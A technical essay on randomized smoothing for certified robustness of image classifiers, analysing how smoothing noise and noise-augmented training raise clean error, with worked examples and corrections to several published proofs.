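# The clean-accuracy cost of randomized smoothing and its dependence on smoothing and training noise

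## Randomized smoothing, noisy training and the error they add

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes the most frequent answer. The smoothed classifier usually misclassifies more unaltered inputs than the original does. To limit this loss, practitioners also train the classifier on noisy data. The remaining error depends on how much noise is used in smoothing and in training, and on how the classes are distributed across the input space.

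### Adversarial examples

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then fail on a copy that looks identical to a person. If someone computed the changes on purpose, the copy is an adversarial example. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give a common example, a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Researchers often measure the size of a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel across its whole range or shift 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Many early defences worked only until someone designed a better attack,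 and *T-VSS* (2026) describes newer models that combine vision and language as highly vulnerable. A certified defence instead proves, for a given input, that no change below a stated size can alter the answer.

### Votes and the certified radius

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced smoothing as such a defence under the name PixelDP. Their proof treated pixels like database records in differential privacy, which adds noise to computations so that no single record has much influence on the output. PixelDP averages a network's scores over repeated draws of noise, which can be added at an inner layer. Cohen and colleagues added the noise to the input, counted votes instead of averaging scores, and proved a tighter guarantee.

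Their procedure starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function from inputs to labels, and an input x. Draw a vector ε of Gaussian noise, independent in every coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation β. Run f on x + ε and record the label. Repeat. The smoothed classifier, written S_β f here, returns the label that f is most likely to give:

S_β f(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, β²I).

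The number β is the smoothing noise (most papers write σ). Let p be the top label's share of the vote. If p is above one half, no change to x smaller than

R = β·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. R is the certified radius.

The proof is short, at least for two classes. Suppose an adversary moves the input from x to x + δ. The votes now come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ, and all that anyone knows about f is that the top label had share p under the Gaussian centred on x. Which f would lose the most votes in the move? At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old is proportional to exp(δ·z/β²), which rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore gives the top label exactly where that ratio is lowest, on the half-space

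δ·(z − x) ≤ β‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p).

This half-space has probability p before the move and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/β ) after it. The probability after the move stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < β·Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certificate. With more than two classes, the radius is (β/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Bounding p_B above by 1 − p_A reduces this to β·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

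If β = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 1.282 and the certified radius is about 0.641. In the worst case, a change of size 0.3 could cut the vote share to Φ(1.282 − 0.6) ≈ 0.75, which is still well above one half. The share could fall to exactly one half if the change were as large as the certified radius.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states explicitly that the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the change, not on the internals of f. Smoothing therefore works with networks too large for other certified methods, but the certificate can understate the smoothed classifier's robustness. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. They also built a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer for every input, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

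The exact value of p can't be computed for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from a finite number of votes. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, 100 votes pick the candidate label, and 100,000 fresh votes give a lower bound on that label's share with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the fresh votes are for the candidate label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius in the example drops from 0.641 to 0.632. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

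A larger guaranteed radius calls for larger β, and the formula shows how strongly. To certify a radius of 1, the vote share must reach Φ(1/β). At β = 1 that is 84.1%. At β = 0.5 it is 97.7%, and at β = 0.25 it is 99.997%, which 100,000 votes cannot establish: even a unanimous ballot only proves a share of 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. The largest radius such a ballot can certify is about 3.81β, or 0.95 at β = 0.25 and 1.91 at β = 0.5. Accordingly, certified accuracy in the full results of Cohen and colleagues is zero at radius 1.0 for β = 0.25 and at radius 2.0 for β = 0.5. (Their summary table pairs radius 2.0 with β = 0.5, which must be a slip; the full results credit the same 19% to β = 1.)

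Raising β also tends to lower p, because the base classifier has to recognise noisier images and recognises fewer of them. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise with β = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5·√3072 ≈ 28. This is more than forty times the radius of 0.641 that it certifies in the example. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls the resulting trade-off between certified accuracy and certified radius fundamental, and tries to reduce it by letting the noise level vary from one input to another.

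### Noise in training

Training only on clean pictures gives a classifier no examples like these noisy copies. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy fell to nearly zero. The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training inputs and keep their labels. The standard deviation of that noise is called the augmentation noise, α.

The certificate does not involve α, because its proof holds for any base classifier, however it was trained. α and β can therefore be chosen separately. β determines what radius is attainable, while α only affects which f goes into the vote. In practice people usually set α = β, as Cohen and colleagues did in their main experiments. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still describe noisy training as necessary for smoothing in practice, and note that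 it may reduce clean accuracy.

There is a reason behind the habit. For the vote at x to go well, f must label x + ε correctly for most draws of ε at level β, so one would like training to maximise the sum, over training examples, of the log-probability of a correct vote. A hard vote has no useful gradient. Cohen and colleagues replace it with the softmax, the smooth function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and then apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

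log E[softmax score of the correct label] ≥ E[log softmax score of the correct label].

The right-hand side is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy data, so minimising that loss at α = β raises a lower bound on (approximately) the desired quantity. This is a reasonable but incomplete argument for α = β. The objective is higher when the correct label takes 99% of the vote than when it takes 51%, and the larger share also gives a larger certified radius. Clean error depends only on which label wins, so the noise level that is best for the certified radius need not be best for clean error.

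### The excess clean error

Write R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y ) for the clean error of a classifier f, the probability of a wrong label on an input X with true label Y that no adversary has altered. The literature also calls it benign risk, natural error or standard error. Let f₀ be the classifier trained without noise and f_α the one trained with augmentation noise α. The excess clean error is

Δ(α,β) = R(S_β f_α) − R(f₀).

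Pal and Sulam (2023) give this definition in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. They study two-class problems and assume that training succeeds perfectly, so that f₀ is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error. The baseline is the classifier one would use, without any vote, if robustness were not a concern, so Δ is the total loss in clean accuracy.

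Adding and subtracting R(f_α) splits the price in two:

Δ(α,β) = [ R(f_α) − R(f₀) ] + [ R(S_β f_α) − R(f_α) ].

The first bracket is the change in error caused by noisy training, and the second is the change caused by voting. Comparing a noise-trained network with its own smoothed version measures only the second, which is easily mistaken for the whole of Δ. If clean training gives 5% error, noisy training 20%, and the vote 21%, then voting adds one point, but Δ is 16 points.

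The two bracketed terms can have opposite signs. If f₀ is the Bayes classifier, no classifier is more accurate, so the training term and Δ are both at least zero. The voting term can still be negative, but its magnitude cannot exceed the training term. For a real network, which is not the Bayes classifier, either term can be positive or negative.

In a small example, inputs are uniform on the line from −10 to 10, with label 1 on [−3, −1] and [1, 3] and label 0 elsewhere. The noise is uniform on [−3, 3] in both training and voting. (Uniform noise keeps the arithmetic exact, but the Gaussian radius formula does not apply to it.) A perfect learner trained without noise makes no errors. Trained with noise, it gives each point x the label more common among the training inputs within distance 3, since those are the inputs that noise could have moved to x. This window of length 6 contains 4 − |x|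 units of label 1 for |x| ≤ 2 and at most 2 units further out, so label 1 reaches half the window only for |x| ≤ 1. The noise-trained classifier therefore assigns label 1 to the gap between the two regions and label 0 everywhere else, which is the reverse of the truth on all of [−3, 3]. In the vote, that gap has length 2 and fills at most a third of any window, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0 everywhere.

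| Classifier | Inputs it labels 1 | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| f₀, no noise | [−3, −1] and [1, 3] | 0 |
| f_α, noisy training only | [−1, 1] | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| S_β f_α, noisy training and vote | none | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| S_β f₀, vote only | [−1, 1] | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The training term is +0.30, the voting term is −0.10, and Δ is 0.20. Comparing f_α only with its own smoothed version would show that voting improved accuracy, but not that a fifth of all inputs, which f₀ classified correctly, are now misclassified. In the last row, α = 0 and Δ is 0.30, so noisy training reduced the final error here even though it made the base classifier much worse.

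Researchers working with real data have mostly studied why accuracy drops. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the drop to smoothing reducing the set of feasible classifiers. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) attribute part of it to decision regions that shrink under the majority vote over noisy inputs and that noisy training may not restore.

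### Robust error, certified accuracy and abstentions

Δ compares clean errors only. The robust error at radius r is the probability that some change of size at most r leads to a wrong answer. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write it as clean error plus boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier is right at X but some permitted change flips its answer. In the example above, f₀ has clean error 0, but every input in [−4, 4] lies within distance 1 of one of its boundaries, so its robust error at radius 1 is 8/20 = 0.40. The smoothed, noise-trained classifier gives the same answer everywhere, so its robust error equals its clean error, 0.20. Clean error has therefore risen by Δ = 0.20, while robust error has halved. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the classes alternate along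 a line in bands as wide as the permitted change. There, the Bayes classifier has clean error 0 and robust error 1, while a constant classifier has one half for both.

An adversary may leave an input unchanged, so any input that the smoothed classifier gets wrong without perturbation also counts as an error at every radius. Robust error is therefore never below clean error, which is Pal and Sulam's reason for studying clean error in a method designed for robustness. Low clean error doesn't guarantee low robust error, however. For example, f₀ has a clean error of 0 and a robust error of 0.40.

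Certified accuracy at radius r is what most papers report: the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Because the certificate can understate the true robustness,

clean error ≤ robust error at r ≤ 1 − certified accuracy at r,

apart from the small chance that a finite ballot misleads. Clean accuracy is therefore a ceiling on certified accuracy. But the two need not move together. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with base classifiers that first clean up the noisy image with a generative model. Replacing one clean-up run with a vote over five lowered clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy, since on easy images the extra votes concentrated on the correct label.

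Abstentions are not part of Δ, which refers to the ideal vote with exact probabilities. They occur when a finite number of votes cannot separate the top two labels. On ImageNet with β = 0.25 and 100 votes per input, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues was right on 65% of inputs, was wrong on 23% and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 votes, the figures were 69%, 30% and 1%. If abstentions count as errors, the error rate is 35% with 100 votes and 31% with 10,000, a four-point difference due to the number of votes rather than Δ. Most of the inputs on which the procedure abstained with 100 votes were ones the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway. The certification procedure is stricter because it requires proof that the top label's share is above one half, while prediction requires only a clear lead over the runner-up. An error rate taken from certified accuracy at radius zero therefore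 tends to overstate the smoothed classifier's clean error slightly.

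## The classifier that noisy training produces

The augmentation noise α enters the excess clean error only through the trained classifier f_α. If training succeeds perfectly, f_α has an exact formula. Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let h(x) be the probability that an input at x has label 1. The Bayes classifier f₀ outputs 1 wherever h(x) is at least one half. A learner trained on noisy data never sees the input X itself. It sees X + V, where V is noise with density p_α, together with the label Y that belongs to X. To make the fewest errors on such data, it should output 1 wherever

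q_α(x) = P( Y = 1 | X + V = x )

is at least one half. This function is called the noisy posterior here, and f_α is the noisy posterior cut off at one half.

### The noisy posterior and the data density

A noisy input at x could have come from many clean ones. If the noise was v, the clean input was x − v, and its label was 1 with probability h(x − v). The noisy posterior averages these probabilities, so it depends on how likely each v is once x is known. Let p_X be the density of the clean inputs. Because V is independent of the data, the joint density of a clean input x − v and a noise value v is p_X(x − v)·p_α(v). Dividing by the total over all v gives the density of V given that X + V = x, and averaging h(x − v) with these weights gives

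q_α(x) = ∫ h(x−v) p_X(x−v) p_α(v) dv / ∫ p_X(x−v) p_α(v) dv.

A clean input therefore counts for more if the noise could easily have moved it to x, and also if many inputs resemble it.

Pal and Sulam use a simpler formula. In their Appendix B the ideal noise-trained classifier is h averaged over the noise alone,

(h ∗ p_α)(x) = ∫ h(x−v) p_α(v) dv,

cut off at one half. The data density has disappeared. Their derivation splits the probability of label 1 according to the value of V, as above, but then weights each value by p_α(v), the density of V before anyone has seen x. They justify this by the independence of V from X. That independence does hold, but the step needs V to be independent of X + V, and it isn't. The version that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2023 contains the same derivation.

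For example, let X be 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, let the label equal X, and let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of X. The sum X + V equals 1 if X = 0 and V = 1 (probability 0.45) or if X = 1 and V = 0 (probability 0.05). Given that the sum is 1, the probability that V = 1 is 0.9, up from one half. The probability of label 1 is therefore 0.1, whereas the unweighted average of h gives one half.

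The error of the simpler formula has a compact expression. A weighted average minus an unweighted one is a covariance divided by the mean weight, so

q_α(x) − (h ∗ p_α)(x) = Cov( h(x−V), p_X(x−V) ) / E[ p_X(x−V) ],

where V has density p_α. The two formulas agree when the data density is constant within the noise's reach of x, since the covariance is then zero. They also agree when h is constant there. If inputs with label 1 are the denser ones near x, the noisy posterior is higher than h ∗ p_α, and f_α can output 1 at points where the simpler formula gives 0.

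How much this matters for Pal and Sulam's theory depends on the theorem. To show that some distribution with a certain property exists, one can choose uniformly distributed data and keep the regions of interest away from the edges, where the formulas agree. Their general upper bound on Δ is meant for any data density, but its proof uses h ∗ p_α. It therefore bounds the error after smoothing the classifier that h ∗ p_α defines, which noisy training need not produce. The uniformity condition fails for photographs, the main data of interest, because they are far from uniformly distributed over the possible pixel values.

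### How far a boundary moves

The density effect is easiest to calculate at a flat boundary. Put the boundary at 0 on a line, with label 1 to the left and label 0 to the right, and let the data be ρ times denser on the left. The noise is uniform between −a and a. A noisy input at a point x between 0 and a could have come from anywhere in the window from x − a to x + a. A length a − x of this window has label 1, and a length a + x has label 0. Weighted by density, label 1 has ρ(a − x) and label 0 has a + x. These are equal at

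x = a(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1),

so the denser side's region expands by this distance. For ρ = 3 and a = 0.4, the shift is 0.2. The unweighted average h ∗ p_α leaves the boundary at 0 whatever ρ is, because a window centred on the boundary always contains equal lengths of both labels.

With Gaussian noise, the same calculation gives a shift of α·Φ⁻¹(ρ/(ρ + 1)). This formula holds in any number of dimensions, because only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move an input across it. The shift is 0.67α for ρ = 3, 1.28α for ρ = 9, and 3.09α for ρ = 1,000. It grows slowly with ρ but has no upper limit, whereas uniform noise cannot move the boundary by more than a.

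Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, with three quarters spread evenly over the left half and one quarter over the right half. A perfect learner trained without noise makes no errors. With a = 0.4, it gives label 1 to everything up to 0.2 and so mislabels 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of clean inputs. A vote under symmetric noise does not move a flat boundary, so the smoothed classifier makes the same errors, and Δ = 0.05. Smoothing f₀ would not have reduced clean accuracy here, provided that f₀ extends its labels sensibly beyond the ends of the interval.

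The shifted boundary nevertheless minimises the error on the noisy training inputs. If the boundary stays at 0, the noise carries 7.5% of all inputs across it from the left and 2.5% from the right, for an error of 10% on noisy inputs. Moving it to 0.2 lowers this error to 7.5%, but raises the error on clean inputs because the regions on either side of the boundary have unequal density.

Unequal density can arise because one class is more common or because it occupies less space. Two equally common classes spread evenly over intervals of length 1 and 3 also give ρ = 3. For classes that differ only in how much space they occupy, Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the compact class has more points near the margin, so noisy training expands it more than the spread-out one. This expansion partly offsets the shrinkage that voting causes, and it can save a small, dense region that voting alone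 would erase. They also warn that at high noise levels compact classes may expand so far that they dominate the others.

### Labels for points off the data

The denominator of the noisy posterior is the density of the noisy inputs. With Gaussian noise this density is positive everywhere, so q_α(x) is defined even at points where clean inputs never occur. The function h is undefined there. The labels f₀ gives these points do not affect its clean error, so training on clean data does not constrain them. But the smoothed classifier's votes come from these points if the clean inputs occupy a thin enough set.

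Suppose that the inputs are points in a plane but all lie on the horizontal axis, spread evenly from −1 to 1, with label 1 on the left half and label 0 on the right. Gaussian noise in the plane moves an input off the axis with probability 1, so the labels on the axis settle none of the votes. Here are two classifiers that make no errors on clean data:

- One continues the boundary straight up and down, giving label 1 to everything left of centre. Its smoothed version makes no errors either.
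- The other gives the correct labels on the axis and label 0 everywhere else. Its smoothed version always outputs 0 and is wrong on half of all inputs.

Both are Bayes classifiers, so defining f₀ as the Bayes classifier does not specify which one it is. Without noisy training, Δ could be 0 or 0.5, depending on which one the learner picks.

Noisy training produces the straight vertical boundary. At a noisy point with horizontal coordinate s and vertical coordinate u, every clean input on the axis contributes the same factor exp(−u²/(2α²)) for its vertical displacement. This factor cancels in the ratio, so q_α depends only on s, and by symmetry it equals one half at s = 0. The smoothed version of the noise-trained classifier therefore makes no errors for any positive α. The unweighted average h ∗ p_α can't give this result because it depends on the values of h off the axis. If h is 0 there,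 h ∗ p_α is 0 everywhere.

Images are probably closer to this case than to data that fill the space around them. A network trained only on clean images still labels noisy copies, but the labels depend on how it happens to extrapolate. This is the most likely reason PixelDP certified almost nothing without noisy training. Theories that assume h is known everywhere leave out this benefit of noisy training.

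### A vote among the training points

A real learner has N training points rather than a density. If each point x_i with label y_i gets equal weight, the integrals in the noisy posterior become sums:

q_α(x) = Σ p_α(x − x_i) over points with label 1 / Σ p_α(x − x_i) over all points.

A learner that perfectly fitted an unlimited supply of noisy copies would thus give x the label whose training points have the greatest total noise density at x. Gao and colleagues use this rule, in effect a weighted vote among the training points, as their model of noisy training. (Their printed definition also multiplies each term by its label, so with labels +1 and −1 the total for −1 could never be positive. Their proof uses the sums without this factor.) Unlike h ∗ p_α, the rule accounts for how densely the training points are packed, because a region with more points adds more terms to the sums.

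Their main theorem concerns which labelings of the training points this rule can reproduce. Without noise, they assume, the learner could fit any labeling of three or more distinct points. They then prove that there is a threshold noise level. Below it, every labeling survives. Above it, some do not. The hardest case is a point whose label differs from that of all the others. It keeps its label only if its own weight exceeds the combined weight of the rest, so for Gaussian noise the threshold is the α at which

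max over i of Σ_{j≠i} exp( −‖x_i − x_j‖²/(2α²) ) = 1.

As α grows, each sum rises towards N − 1, so it eventually exceeds 1 when there are three or more points but never when there are two.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with nine points in a plane, eight labelled +1 and one labelled −1, and noise that is uniform on a disc. The two +1 points nearest the −1 point are 0.5 and 0.75 away from it. With a disc of radius 1/8, no point affects the label the rule gives another, so the rule reproduces all nine labels. At radius 1/2, the nearest +1 point lies exactly on the edge of the disc around the −1 point and, if the edge counts, its label cancels the −1. At radius 2, the disc contains three +1 points, so the rule labels the −1 point +1.

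The proof has a gap that can be closed for Gaussian noise and two classes. It shows that the lone point loses its label when the rule starts from that labeling, and concludes that no other labeling could lead to it either. That does not follow automatically. To repair the theorem, write a labeling as a vector s of +1s and −1s and the weights as a matrix K with entries exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/(2α²)). The rule turns s into T(s) = sign(Ks). Choosing the signs in this way makes T(s)ᵀKs as large as possible, so

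T(s)ᵀKs ≥ sᵀKs, strictly if any label changes.

If every labeling could still result from some starting point, T would permute the 2ᴺ labelings. Because K is positive definite, T(s)ᵀKs is at most the average of T(s)ᵀK T(s) and sᵀKs. If T is a permutation, these two terms have the same sum over all labelings, so the sum of T(s)ᵀKs is at most the sum of sᵀKs. This contradicts the first inequality if T changes any label. Therefore, some labeling cannot result from any starting point, although it need not be the one in the published proof.

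The threshold probably explains little of the accuracy that noisy training loses on images. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were all at distance d from each other, the threshold would be d/√(2 ln 49,999), or about 0.21d. Two such images that differ by a typical 0.1 at each pixel value are 5.5 apart, which gives a threshold of about 1.2, and unrelated photographs usually differ by more. A tight cluster lowers the threshold (three points at distance d from each other already give 0.85d), but photographs in a tight cluster mostly share a label. The theorem is also about whether all labelings survive, but clean error depends only on the true labeling.

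Perfect training on a finite set has another problem. At α = 0.5, if one training image has a squared distance to x of 100 and another of 105, the nearer one gets e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the weight. The rule then effectively copies the label of the nearest training image, which is a poor way to recognise photographs from raw pixels. A network trained with noise generalises better than this rule, so it can't be close to the exact optimum for its own noisy training set. The density version of q_α describes what a learner would reach with unlimited clean data and unlimited noise samples.

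Gao and colleagues also see an advantage in losing labelings, since a learner with fewer possible labelings needs fewer training examples. The bound they cite on the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of labelings, divided by the tolerated error. Eliminating half of all labelings lowers the bound by ln 2 divided by that error, or about 14 examples for an error of 5%.

### Clusters that noise merges

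If each class consists of Gaussian clusters, the noisy posterior has a closed form. Gaussian noise of standard deviation α raises a cluster's variance from σ₀² to σ₀² + α² and leaves its centre and its share of the data unchanged. Mohapatra and colleagues study such a case in one dimension. One class has half of the data, in a single cluster at 0. The other has a large cluster at −a, with a share ½ − w of all data, and a small one far away at ka, with a share w. They train the ideal classifier on noisy data and then smooth it.

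Their first theorem states that if k > 1/(2w) − 1, the region of the central class grows in proportion to α². This condition holds exactly when the mean of the split class, a(2w(k + 1) − 1), is positive, so that the few distant points on the right outweigh the large cluster on the left. When the noise is much wider than the data, the distribution of each class is close to a single broad bell curve, and the positions of these curves determine most labels. The split class's curve is centered slightly to the right, so the classifier assigns inputs on the left to the central class, even where most of the split class's inputs are. It assigns inputs on the left to the split class again only beyond a distance that grows with α².

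The second theorem shrinks each cluster to a point. If k > e²/w − 1 and the noise exceeds a stated level, the smoothed classifier gets the large cluster of the split class wrong. Take a = 1, w = 0.1 and k = 80, so that the central class has half of the data at 0 and the split class has 40% at −1 and 10% at 80. The stated level is then 42.3. A direct calculation gives a far lower one. Unless the noise is very large, the point at 80 has no influence near −1, and the central class wins at −1 as soon as

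0.5·exp(−1/(2α²)) > 0.4,

which means α > 1.50. With β = α, the vote agrees with the noise-trained classifier there. From a noise level of 1.50 upwards, then, 40% of all inputs get the wrong label, although clean training would have made no errors. The theorem's condition is sufficient, but the damage begins at a noise level 28 times smaller.

Mohapatra and colleagues measure the damage as the gap in accuracy between the two classes, which they give as 1 − w, or 0.9 here. By their definition, it should be 1 − 2w, or 0.8. The classifier is always right on the central class, but it is right on the split class only at the distant point, which holds 0.1/0.5 = 20% of that class's inputs.

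This example needs the remote cluster only for the arithmetic. The clusters at 0 and −1 hold 50% and 40% of the data, and once the noise blurs them together, the classifier gives both the label of the heavier one. The same density effect occurs at the flat boundary, where a larger imbalance produced a much smaller error because the boundary moved only part of the way into the sparser region.

### Training noise equal to smoothing noise

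*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives a likelihood argument for α = β. The true conditional probability minimises expected cross-entropy over all functions, so with α = β a perfect learner learns the noisy posterior q_β, and the base classifier is q_β thresholded at one half.

This classifier differs from the one with the lowest clean error because cross-entropy only bounds the log-probability of a correct vote, and because the log-probability rewards large vote shares as well as correct predictions. Mohapatra and colleagues likewise say that noisy training fails to cancel the shrinkage because of "inconsistent learning objectives".

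Both gaps have a definite size in the flat-boundary example, with three quarters of the data on the left and uniform noise of half-width 0.4 in both training and voting. Consider base classifiers that output 1 up to some boundary t and 0 beyond it. An input at 0 then gives label 1 a vote share of p = (t + 0.4)/0.8. If t moves slightly to the right, the expected log-probability of a correct vote changes at the rate

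0.25·ln(1 − p) − 0.75·ln p.

This is zero when p³ = 1 − p, so p ≈ 0.682 and t ≈ 0.146.

| Quantity optimised | Boundary t | Clean error after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error itself | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of a correct vote | 0.146 | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy on noisy data | 0.2 | 5% |

The preference for large vote shares accounts for the move from 0 to 0.146, and the bound accounts for the rest, from 0.146 to 0.2. The move from 0 to 0.146 is a mistake only if the aim is low clean error rather than large certified radii.

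The argument also compares classifiers at a fixed training noise, so it does not prove that α = β beats other values of α. In fact, α = β has no special role in either the flat-boundary case or the case of data on a line in the plane. At the flat boundary, α = 0 is best for every β, because any positive α adds errors. For data on a line, α = 0 leaves the votes undetermined, and every positive α gives a smoothed classifier without errors.

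## How voting under noise changes decision regions

Once training has fixed the base classifier, the vote can still change its labels. Take two classes, and let D be the set of inputs that the base classifier labels 1. A noisy copy of x votes for label 1 exactly when it lands in D, so the smoothed classifier outputs 1 on the set

D_β = { x : P( x + ε lies in D ) ≥ ½ }.

Pal and Sulam write voting under noise as a blur followed by a cut-off. They take the function that is 1 on the decision region D and 0 elsewhere, average it over the noise, and keep the points where the average is at least one half. The resulting region depends only on the shape of D and the noise.

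If D lies inside a larger set E, every vote for D is also a vote for E, so D_β lies inside E_β. Mohapatra and colleagues use this fact to replace an irregular region with a ball or cone that contains it, because they can calculate how voting changes those shapes.

### Flat and curved boundaries

The simplest region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A point at depth t inside it gets a vote share of Φ(t/β), which is at least one half whenever t ≥ 0. The vote therefore leaves a half-space unchanged for every β and in any number of dimensions. The certified radius at that point is β·Φ⁻¹(Φ(t/β)) = t, the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues conclude that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and that their certificate is exact in this case.

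Where the region D bulges outward, half of the noisy copies of a boundary point fall on the inner side of the tangent plane, but some of those miss D because D curves away from the plane. Fewer than half of the copies therefore land in D, and the point changes label. At a dent the opposite happens, and D expands.

Numerical analysts have used the same operation for decades to move boundaries on purpose. As *The iterative convolution-thresholding method (ICTM) for image segmentation* (2019) recounts, Merriman, Bence and Osher proposed in 1992 to let a region's indicator function spread like heat for a time τ and then cut it off at one half. Heat flow for a time τ is a Gaussian blur with variance 2τ in each coordinate, so one step with τ = β²/2 is exactly a two-class Gaussian vote. Swartz and Yip (2017), in *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature*, give a new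 proof that many small steps converge to motion by mean curvature, in which each piece of the boundary moves at a speed equal to its mean curvature. For a single vote with small β, this corresponds to a shift of about

(β²/2)·(κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_{d−1}),

where the κs are the boundary's curvatures in its d − 1 directions. A flat boundary has none and stays put. At a saddle, positive and negative curvatures can cancel. On a sphere of radius r every curvature is 1/r, so the shift is (d − 1)β²/(2r), and a boundary that looks almost flat in each direction can still move a long way if there are thousands of directions. The formula only holds while the shift is small compared with the region, and randomized smoothing often uses more noise than that.

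### Intervals

An interval has no curvature at its ends, so voting changes it only when the noise is wide enough to reach from one end past the other. If D = [−1, 1] and the noise is uniform between −b and b, the vote share at x is the fraction of the window from x − b to x + b that lies in D. When b ≤ 2, exactly half of the window at x = 1 lies in D. Points just outside D get less than half and points inside get at least half, so the region is unchanged. When b > 2, the whole region disappears at once, because D's length of 2 is then less than half the window's length of 2b.

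No predicted label changes until b exceeds 2, but the vote share at the centre starts to fall earlier. It is 1 for b ≤ 1, then falls as 1/b and reaches one half at b = 2. If the inputs are spread evenly over [−10, 10] and the base classifier is always right, the clean error is 0 up to b = 2 and 10% above it.

Gaussian noise makes the step only slightly more gradual. The share at x is Φ((1 − x)/β) + Φ((1 + x)/β) − 1, which is less than one half at x = 1 for every positive β, so the ends of the interval move inward. They move by less than 0.0001 at β = 0.5, and the interval still reaches from −0.93 to 0.93 at β = 1. About half of its length remains at β = 1.4, where it reaches from −0.48 to 0.48, and it disappears at β = 1/Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 1.48.

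### Balls

For a ball of radius r in d dimensions, the centre has the highest vote share, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove by induction on d. A noisy copy of the centre stays in the ball if the noise is shorter than r. The squared length of Gaussian noise is β² times a χ² variable with d degrees of freedom, the sum of d squared standard Gaussians. The ball therefore disappears when

β > r / √( median of χ² with d degrees of freedom ).

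The median is close to d − ⅔, so the threshold is roughly r/√d.

Before that point the ball shrinks. A noisy copy of a point at distance s from the centre has squared distance s² + 2sβZ + β²χ² from the centre, where Z is the component of the standardised noise that points away from the centre. In high dimensions the χ² term stays close to d, and the term with Z is as often negative as positive. The typical squared distance is then s² + dβ², as if the noise were always perpendicular to the line from the centre. The point keeps its label when this is at most r², so the smoothed region is approximately a ball of radius

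√( r² − dβ² ).

The approximation is accurate only when d is large. For r = 1, d = 3 and β = 0.5, it gives a radius of 0.50, but the exact radius is about 0.68.

Mohapatra and colleagues call a region bounded if it fits inside some ball, and they say that it shrinks if the smallest ball containing it gets smaller. They allow for c classes. A label needs at least a share of 1/c to win, so they track the set where the share is at least 1/c. This set contains the true smoothed region, and if it shrinks or vanishes, the true region has no room outside it. Their Theorem 3 states that a bounded region inside a ball of radius r shrinks if

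β > r√c / √(2(d − 1)),

and their Theorem 4 states that a ball vanishes if β > r√c/√d. (They print the second condition in a form that reads like a lower bound on the vanishing point, and call it one, but their proof gives an upper bound.) For r = 1 and two classes, the thresholds compare as follows.

| Dimensions d | Exact vanishing β | Theorem 4: vanished by | Theorem 3: shrinks above |
|---|---|---|---|
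| 2 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.816 | 0.707 |
| 30 | 0.185 | 0.258 | 0.186 |
| 50 | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| 3,072 | 0.0180 | 0.0255 | 0.0180 |

Mohapatra and colleagues also computed vanishing points numerically, obtaining 0.651 for d = 3, 0.184 for d = 30 and 0.141 for d = 50. These match the exact column to within about 1%. The value given by their Theorem 4 is about 41% too high in high dimensions. The theorem also requires d ≥ 2. The lemma behind it is stated for every d, but for the interval (d = 1) it would give a vanishing point of 1.41, below the true 1.48.

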